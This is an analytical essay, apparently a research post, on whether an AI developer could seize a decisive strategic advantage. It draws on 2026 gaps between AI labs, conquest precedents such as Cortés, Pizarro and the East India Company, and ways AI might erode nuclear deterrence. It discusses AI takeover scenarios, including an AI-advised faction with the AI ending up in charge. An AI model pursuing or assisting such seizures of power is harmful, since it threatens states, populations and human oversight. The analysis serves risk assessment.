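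This is a problem even though Kokotajlo had also argued that a project needs a shorter lead when progress is faster. The shorter lead contains just as many ideas, since 30 years at 10 ideas a year and three years at 100 ideas a year both come to 300. The leader in the example therefore needs a lead of 300 ideas, but it had only 30 when progress sped up. It has to discover the other 270 itself and keep them secret, while its competitors do the same with their own discoveries. Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

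### What Kokotajlo kept

He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. He also listed ways a lead could help a project get further ahead: the best-known project attracts talent and investment, a large company can lobby for rules that burden newcomers, and a product with more users may provide more data. He thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than in the past, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. He admitted he was somewhat confused, because his model made sudden takeovers look difficult while history seemed to him full of them, including the Spanish conquests in the Americas.

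His guess that a company with 30 per cent of strategically relevant research could gain a decisive strategic advantage also comes from the 2021 review. The numbers in the example show roughly when this could be true. If the world finds 100 ideas a year and one company finds and hides 30 of them, the company will need nine years to add the 270 it needs. If progress is 10 times faster, it will hide 300 ideas a year and need about eleven months. A company with 10 per cent of the research would need nearly three years even at that speed. These times are too short, because they assume that competitors publish everything and never rediscover what the company is hiding. The guess is plausible for a very fast transition, but much less so for one at the slow end of Christiano's range.

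### How far ahead are the leaders in 2026?

Nobody can count ideas this way, but several groups measure how long followers take to match the leaders' test scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many tests on one scale. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a similar Progress Index.

The top laboratories are very close in capability. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on the Progress Index.

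The lead has also changed hands. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with entries as recent as late 2026) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI then dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models began to improve faster, by a similar amount, only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

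The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is larger. Many of the best are Chinese. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each model's score on the Progress Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap in cyber capability, as does the UK's AI Security Institute, whose finding appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

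| Capability and models compared | Date | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, best open-weight models | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General, best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, open-weight models | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
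| General, Amazon Ergo (American) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cyber, best open-weight models | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These lags depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days simply because a month passed. The lag also seems to be longer in cyber capability than in general capability, so a developer's lead may be greatest in the kind of narrow capability that matters most here.

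Four months is about a third of a year, near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. But a lead that short is supposed to be enough only when technology in general is advancing 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. AI is advancing very quickly, but the world economy grows by only about 3 per cent a year, and at that pace a country whose weapons were four months newer than its neighbour's would have almost no advantage. The table also shows the lead over the best open-weight models, whereas a developer trying to dominate the world would first have to deal with its closest competitor, which may be only weeks behind or level with it.

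If Kokotajlo's correction is right, and most progress is public, these lags should shrink as AI progress accelerates, but they show no clear trend so far. Raschka's figures for models at their release include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and, in 2026, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. This is a weak test because Epoch AI dates the main acceleration of the frontier to April 2024, before any of these models came out, and people disagree about whether it has accelerated again since.

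### What the laboratories hold back

All these comparisons use models that the public can try. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of the models it has trained since GPT-3.5, including an internal one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of this measure has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Competitors can see OpenAI's progress from the figures, but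 not the methods behind it.

Anthropic guards its methods in a similar way. It let METR, an outside evaluator, see confidential evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic is hoarding in Kokotajlo's sense, while also selling its models widely.

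METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. If two developers started level and one moved twice as fast, it would be six months ahead after half a year. At 1.3 times the speed, it would be less than two months ahead.

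Whether Anthropic is pulling away this way depends on why it sped up. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was adopting the large-scale training of reasoning models that had sped up OpenAI a year before. If so, Anthropic was catching up, and OpenAI got about a year of faster progress from a major advance before a close competitor matched it.

Private models add to a developer's lead over its competitors only if those competitors don't have equally good ones. If every laboratory holds back a model that is three months ahead of its public one, the gaps between the laboratories are the same as the gaps between their public models. Their lead over everyone else, including governments and the makers of open-weight models, is three months longer than it appears.

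### If algorithms matter most

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed partly about where AI progress comes from. Christiano thought that computing power, energy, data and other software drove most of it. Kokotajlo gave more weight to clever people having ideas, which a company can keep to itself much more easily.

Recent evidence favours Kokotajlo on this point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. *My picture of the present in AI* separately estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress. A developer could therefore gain a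 lead without owning more chips than its competitors, because anyone with enough money can order chips but cannot buy training methods like Anthropic's.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, however, and Christiano's objection partly survives for that reason. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

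(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

where labour includes work done by AI. In this model, a developer that gave up so much revenue that it had half its competitor's research compute would progress at 73 per cent of the competitor's speed. It would need about 76 per cent more research labour to make up the difference. That is a real handicap, but a developer with much better AI researchers could overcome it. METR estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, but Tadepalli argues that allowing for the growth in research compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

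Some algorithms are more useful to a developer with more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times as large. A developer short of compute would gain less from hoarding such a technique, but a competitor with less compute than the leader would also gain less from stealing it. This gives some protection to a leader that also has plenty of compute.

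The size of Kokotajlo's "wind" is harder to establish. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better methods made training 3.7 times as efficient and better data made it 12 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, public progress alone made training nearly twice as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the total gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. On these figures, private discoveries would account for much of the gain. But Patel and Han's largest training runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and techniques that work best at large scale would hardly show up in them. Public research probably accounts for more of the total than this comparison suggests.

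Followers also need less compute than the leader did. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute required to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 about six months after Grok 4's release, with roughly an eightieth of its estimated training compute. A critic of the MIRI estimate replied that it depends heavily on a few models, including Grok, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Followers would find it harder to catch up with so little compute if the leader's methods were already efficient and the leader could keep them secret.

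## Have small groups with a narrow advantage conquered larger societies?

Kokotajlo bases his belief that history is full of sudden takeovers largely on the Spanish conquests in the Americas. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes how a few hundred men brought down empires of millions within a few years, with technology he considers only moderately better than their opponents'. If he is right, an AI developer might not need to outproduce the rest of the world before dominating it.

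Readers had already debated the example in the comments on Katja Grace's 2014 post. One called the Spaniards a clear case of decisive strategic advantage, and added that they had succeeded twice, so it was not a fluke. Another replied that hostage-taking and accidental epidemics accounted for much of their success, and doubted that the Spaniards had ever held such an advantage. Historians disagree about many of the same points.

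### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million inhabitants, including more than 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the city's people, the Mexica, rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses.

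Cortés began his final assault in May 1521. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's army at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards therefore made up about 1 per cent of their own side, and the two armies may have been about equal in size.

Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native help. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he first arrived and then joined him, providing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and shelter. Spain later imposed direct rule, though Tlaxcala bargained for some autonomy for the rest of the century. Carballo thinks the Tlaxcalans had expected a different outcome because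 a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects but did not try to run their politics or religion.

For this reason Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the picture of a few outnumbered Spaniards toppling great empires at astonishing speed. Kokotajlo answered, in the discussion of Grace's post, that an AI would have allies too. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them advised by an AI that somehow ends up in charge. On this view, a small actor wins partly by recruiting allies.

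Comparing only the resources that each side starts with overlooks how much a small group can grow by gaining allies. Cortés increased the size of his force at least 160-fold in two years, and he could not have paid for such an army. Spanish weapons made him worth joining, but so many people joined because they hated the Aztecs, a hatred he exploited but had not created. His success therefore depended on an existing division as well as a narrow advantage. A developer that hoped to grow in the same way would have to find a division as deep, and allies who misjudged the developer as badly as Cortés's allies misjudged him.

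### Did smallpox win the war?

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in the spring of 1520, with an expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. It reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. When commenters told Kokotajlo that disease explained the conquest, he replied that Cortés had captured the emperor and fled the city before smallpox arrived there, and that the epidemic killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He concluded that disease had fairly little to do with the victory.

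The dates are right, but they are also evidence against the argument. Cortés had lost before the epidemic reached the capital and won only after it had passed through.

In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, McCaa (1994) used Spanish and native-language accounts to test another historian's claim that the smallpox epidemic had been mild. He concluded that it killed between a tenth and a half of the population, probably near the middle of that range. The number of deaths is harder to estimate. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts it at 5 to 8 million, which is more than the lowest estimates of Mexico's entire population before the conquest.

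The deaths of leaders may have mattered more than the total number of deaths. Cuitláhuac, the emperor whose forces had driven the Spaniards out, died of smallpox after ruling for eighty days. A new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns to make sure they obeyed. Cuitláhuac's young successor had no time to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one by one, often by diplomacy. McCaa shows that Cortés also gained from deaths on his own side, because native communities asked him to choose replacements for chiefs who had died. This gave him a power over appointments that he had not gained by fighting. Most Spaniards were immune to smallpox because they had caught it as children.

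Kokotajlo suggested that disease helped the Spaniards mainly by causing chaos they could exploit, which fits McCaa's evidence well. This explanation also narrows the precedent, because a small force with better weapons and political skill beat a much larger society during one of the worst disasters in its history.

### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. Wiener, in *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, counts 167 Spaniards against an Inca empire of 10 million people. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor a few years earlier, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. In 1532 Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting in Cajamarca, ambushed his lightly armed attendants and captured him. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom, killed Atahualpa anyway and marched on the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Incas from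 the losing side of the civil war and of peoples who resented Inca rule.

Capturing the Inca emperor was so effective partly because a small minority already ruled the empire through a chain of command that ended in him. According to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), only about 100,000 ethnic Incas, or about 1 per cent of the population, ruled the empire's 8 to 10 million inhabitants. By capturing the emperor, Pizarro put himself at the top of that chain. The Maya of Yucatán and Guatemala had no such ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

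In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and besieged them in Cuzco. *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) describes the Spanish cavalry as all but invincible and says the city held out until reinforcements arrived from across the Americas. Yet Manco's troops wiped out four columns of reinforcements, trapping some in mountain gorges where horses were little use. Within about four years of the Spanish invasion, the Incas had learned to counter cavalry. But by then the Spaniards held the capital and could replace their losses by sea, and they took the last Inca stronghold in 1572.

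### Weapons, experience and the case of the Portuguese

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He thinks 500 local warriors could not have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He attributes the difference to experience. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for a generation, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, whereas neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had ever dealt with invaders from overseas.

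Experience probably mattered, but the gap in weapons was larger than he allows. Steel armour, iron weapons and cavalry had been used in Europe and Asia since ancient times but were unknown in the Americas. Historians still argue about which of them mattered most. Restall gives more credit to the long steel sword than to guns or horses. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, finds him less convincing when he disputes that Spanish weapons were generally superior.

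The Portuguese conquests in the Indian Ocean are a rough comparison, because they happened at the same time but without the epidemics. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did, but between 1507 and 1515 he captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the most valuable ports in the region. Kokotajlo takes this as proof that a small force could win without help from disease.

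Small Portuguese forces also made conquests around the Indian Ocean, where people already had steel, horses and gunpowder and did not die of European diseases, but they won much less than similar Spanish forces did in the Americas. Albuquerque held a chain of ports that his ships could supply and defend, and he never ruled the large states behind them. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea to rival merchants, as their plan required. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution owed little to military innovation. He attributes it to the Europeans' ability to win local allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful non-Western states.

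### A company takes over Bengal

The English East India Company resembles an AI developer more closely, because it was a business that answered to shareholders. Merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its first attempt at conquest failed. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost several trading posts. The emperor Aurangzeb let it resume business only after it begged his pardon and paid a fine.

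By the 1750s the Mughal empire had broken up into provinces whose rulers fought one another. Bengal, one of the richest, had perhaps 20 million people. Its ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, seized the East India Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. The following year Robert Clive, a Company officer, fought him at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, and Siraj had about 50,000. Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's senior commanders, and with bankers who wanted a new ruler. Most of Siraj's army stood aside during the battle. The Company lost about 20 men and put Mir Jafar on the throne.

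The Company's military advantage is easier to see at Buxar in 1764 than at Plassey, which was decided more by conspiracy than by fighting. At Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops beat roughly 40,000 men fighting for three allied rulers, including the Mughal emperor. The Company's infantry, again mostly Indian, had learned to fire in disciplined volleys and was supported by light field guns. In August 1765 the defeated emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for an annual payment.

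Before the grant, the Company shipped silver from Europe to pay for Indian cloth. Afterwards, it could buy the cloth with Bengal's taxes and use the rest to pay soldiers. By 1803 it had an army of about 200,000.

The Company soon needed this money, because Indian rulers were copying its methods. They hired European officers, trained their own infantry and bought modern guns. In 1780 the army of Mysore, in southern India, destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 at Pollilur. The Company won the later wars largely because it could raise more money and replace its losses. Its narrow advantage had lasted long enough to win it a tax base, and after that it no longer needed to be so far ahead on the battlefield.

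This is the most worrying precedent for AI, because a developer might also turn a brief lead into a more lasting advantage. The developer would have to do so much faster, because the Company had about twenty years before its rivals' infantry could match its own, while makers of open-weight models are only months behind the leading AI laboratories.

### How the British state took over the Company

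The Company never had to fight its own government. A Royal Navy squadron and a regiment of the royal army took part in its 1757 campaign, and Britain's wars with France gave ministers a reason to support it. But as its territory grew, Parliament became more willing to intervene in its affairs.

In 1769 and 1770 a famine in Bengal killed millions of people. By 1772 the East India Company could not pay its debts and asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and required the Company to show ministers its correspondence about Indian government and revenue. In 1783 the Company helped to defeat a bill that would have handed its powers to commissioners named by Parliament, but the India Act of 1784 still put the Company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly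 on trade with India in 1813 and closed its commercial business in 1833, which left it governing India on the state's behalf. After a major rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territory and army in 1858.

The East India Company came to rule much of the Indian subcontinent, but it did not become strong enough to resist Britain, where its directors lived. The British state took 93 years after the grant of 1765 to prevail. It asserted control mainly when the Company was in trouble and needed money or troops, and the Company kept conquering for most of that time.

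### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. If a large lead in one kind of weapon were enough to dominate the world, the United States should have been able to do so then.

At first, however, the country had very few bombs. According to figures the government later declassified, it had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In the middle of 1948 only about 30 of its bombers could carry them. In September 1945 a general on the air staff circulated a study of how many bombs the country would need to be ready to attack "any other world power or combination of powers" (Norstad, 1945). The study's minimum was 123, which the United States did not reach until 1949.

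That year a committee of officers from all three services estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 target areas in the Soviet Union over about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity temporarily by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to critically weaken its leaders' control. It thought most Soviet citizens would become more united and more willing to fight.

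The officers also thought that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would later slow it down. Their estimates were optimistic about the bombing, because the committee had been told to assume that every bomb would reach its target. The commenter objected to the supposed American advantage on the grounds that the Soviet Union had survived far worse in 1941 and 1942, and the estimates make that objection seem sound. About 27 million Soviet people died in the war against Germany, ten times the committee's highest figure.

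Harmon and colleagues called the atomic bomb the only way to do rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and they recommended using it early if war came. But they thought the campaign would also need armies, and the United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans proposed using the monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country outside its alliances that began to make atomic weapons. This aim was more modest than conquering the Soviet Union, and it comes close to Pimpale's test of a decisive advantage, which is the ability and will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology.

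Even this would have required knowing where the Soviet facilities were and how far the work had progressed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* recounts that American experts expected no Soviet bomb before 1952, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A president who planned to strike at the last safe moment would have been about three years too late. An AI developer might have the same difficulty, since it can measure its own progress much better than a secretive rival's.

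Calls for preventive war grew louder after the US nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to, and the air force suspended him.

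NSC-68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, made the most considered case against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, even though its main author, Paul Nitze, was hawkish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* says the paper provided the intellectual basis for a vast military buildup. Among its reasons for opposing a surprise attack were that it would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender, that it would leave the Soviets able to overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

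The stockpile and the 1949 estimates show that, for most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States could not have dominated the world by bombing alone. The treatment of Matthews and Anderson shows that its leaders also would not have tried in 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five.

The American stockpile of atomic bombs was small partly by choice, so it is hard to separate limited means from restraint completely. A government bent on domination would have kept more of its army and built bombs faster, but nobody knows whether that would have been enough. The American case is good evidence that a powerful weapon does not automatically let its owner rule other countries, but much weaker evidence about what a ruthless government could have done with the same head start.

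### From conquerors to developers

An actor with a small share of the world's resources can still be dangerous. Pizarro's men numbered about one for every 60,000 people in the empire they attacked, while OpenAI's revenue is about one part in 2,400 of world output. Population and revenue are different measures, but Pizarro's example shows that small size alone is not a good reason to dismiss the danger from AI developers.

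The conquistadors had more failures than Kokotajlo suggests when he argues that he did not just pick out a few lucky winners. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with more than 600 soldiers, wandered through the American south-east for years and conquered nothing, and about half of his men died. These expeditions had the same steel, horses and diseases as the successful ones. Even a low success rate would be alarming if success meant taking over the world, but we cannot infer the rate from the famous victories.

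The victims in Mexico and Peru also had almost no warning. Atahualpa did not know what had happened to Moctezuma, and Pizarro captured him in much the same way. Societies that see the danger in time can do better. Japan's leaders already knew that Britain had defeated China when American warships arrived in 1853, and within about fifty years Japan had built an industrial economy and a navy that could beat Russia's. Governments today can buy access to the leading AI models and read arguments about how a developer might seize power. They have more warning than Atahualpa did, though a developer could still surprise them with a system it kept secret.

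The conquerors also had the backing of a state, even when they disobeyed it. Cortés defeated the force sent to arrest him, but he still claimed to act for the king of Spain, sent the king treasure and depended on ships from Spanish ports. The king made him governor in 1522 and removed him within a few years. In Peru, Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled against the Crown, and royal officials executed him in 1548. In Mexico, Peru and India, small groups seized large territories, and each time their home government ended up in control.

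## Could military superiority defeat states with nuclear weapons?

In a 2014 comment on Grace's post, Diegocaleiro suggested that a developer might need to dominate only "a small targeted fraction of the economy", such as the world's armies.

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, only 2.5 per cent of world output, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. The United States spent a third of this, and the top 15 countries spent 80 per cent. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion falls between the military budgets of Japan ($62 billion) and France ($68 billion), though a year's revenue would not buy forces like theirs.

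Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that war also takes large investments in personnel and equipment. He thought that a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict in 2014, because the world was completely unprepared, but he would have been surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. Armed forces have since begun to adapt. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, notably for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

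### What better designs leave out

A developer might design better weapons than any government but be unable to make many of them. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Global arms-industry revenue climbs to record in 2025, SIPRI reports*, reports that the 100 largest arms manufacturers had revenue of $766 billion, equivalent to about a quarter of world military spending. Much of the rest pays for soldiers, fuel, bases and repairs, which a better design does not provide.

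The war in Ukraine shows how much the quantity of weapons matters. SIPRI notes that as the war became one of attrition, Russia began buying large numbers of cheaper weapons, and its drones partly made up for the loss of expensive equipment such as aircraft and armoured vehicles. Even so, Russia spent more than twice as much as Ukraine in 2025 without winning.

More money would not remove these limits quickly. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) describes the bottlenecks in American production of nuclear weapons. One is the plutonium core, or pit, that a warhead needs. In some years of the Cold War the United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 pits. Its goal is now 80 a year, and the laboratory at Los Alamos has recently made fewer than ten. Acton and Panda think that expanding production would take decades even with unlimited funding, partly because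 so few people have the necessary skills. AI could speed up design and training, but a developer would start without plutonium, shipyards or weapons workers.

Drones would be easier to make, since ordinary electronics factories can produce many of the parts. Autonomous weapons also need fewer soldiers, so AI could probably help most with a shortage of personnel. It could help much less with a lack of territory, because a developer's factories, test ranges and data centres all stand on some state's land, and the police could enter them long before the weapons were ready. The developer could avoid this by gaining control of a state, but then it would rely on the state's forces as well as its own superior designs.

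### Why a larger economy cannot dominate a nuclear state

Even if a developer, or a state using its systems, built the best conventional forces in the world, it would still face nine states with nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if it can suffer a nuclear attack and still launch a devastating one in return. Attacking such a state would be suicidal, however strong the attacker was in other ways. The United States protects its capability by spreading its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks.

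In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they think technological superiority from AI will not let one state completely dominate another while nuclear deterrence holds. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy, because a richer state could support a bigger and better army. Winter-Levy argues that a second-strike capability breaks this link. The US economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States dominates neither country.

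On this view, which draws on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, contests between nuclear states depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and will take greater risks. The weaker side can therefore refuse to concede what matters most to it, such as its territory or the survival of its regime.

North Korea is an imperfect example, because it survived for half a century after the Korean War before it first tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. China's support and the artillery within range of Seoul protected it during that time. But this strengthens the case against judging power by economic output, since a thousandfold advantage in output has not brought control of a small, poor country.

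Nuclear weapons protect much less than everything their owners want. Acton and Panda point out that a threat to use them is most credible when a state's existence is in danger. Russia's arsenal did not stop Ukraine from fighting for the regions Russia had annexed, or from seizing some Russian territory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, infer that a country far ahead in AI could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of much of the world, even if it never dared to invade them. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

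An actor that won every such war would still not have defeated the nuclear states, which produce more than half of world output. The United States has also promised to defend more than thirty allies. An actor with unbeatable conventional forces might become the most powerful in the world, but it would not have complete domination in Bostrom's sense.

A company is hard to threaten with nuclear weapons because it has no cities of its own. But its staff and data centres are in particular countries, and a nuclear state could hold those countries' governments responsible for the company's actions. Those governments would then have a strong reason to stop the company themselves.

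### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Lalwani describes three ways to undo a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could prevent the rival from ordering or launching a response, or it could shoot down the missiles the rival launched. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI might help with all three. It calls the result a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could impose its will on its rivals.

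Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that large constellations of satellites could detect submarines from the wakes they leave on the surface, or with lasers that reach about 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow them.

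Each of these methods has limits. The lasers need clear weather, and the satellites can locate a submarine only temporarily. Most underwater drones cannot travel far or communicate secretly over long distances, so covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where the two countries could sabotage foreign sensors and mislead them with recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

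Submarines have sometimes been easier to find than this suggests. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The advantage lasted as long as it did partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks US tracking was still never good enough for a disarming strike.

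AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China has displayed its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system on. Better recognition could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale adds that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons during peacetime, so a surprise attacker would already know where they were.

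Once alerted, however, the defender can disperse its launchers and use cheap countermeasures such as tunnels, decoy trucks and nets over roads. It does not need AI as good as the attacker's to do this. AI could also help the defender to deceive the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists a "fog of war machine", which would generate elaborate deceptions, among the threats to deterrence, but such a machine would be as useful to a state hiding its launchers as to the state looking for them. Lalwani cites the RAND scholar Edward Geist for the possibility that AI-designed deception could cancel out improvements in surveillance.

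### Disrupting command and control

An attacker might instead try to stop a rival's leaders from learning of an attack or ordering a response. The American system for detecting attacks and ordering a response has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and communication links. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI would not help much against such a bunker, because the attacker's problem is destroying it rather than finding it.

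Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. Vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, and even a short delay could help an attacker that was also striking submarines and launchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also describes AI as a potential new threat to command and control. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack a warning system outright, but he thinks that AI that can find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, might confuse the system, delay it or make its operators trust it less.

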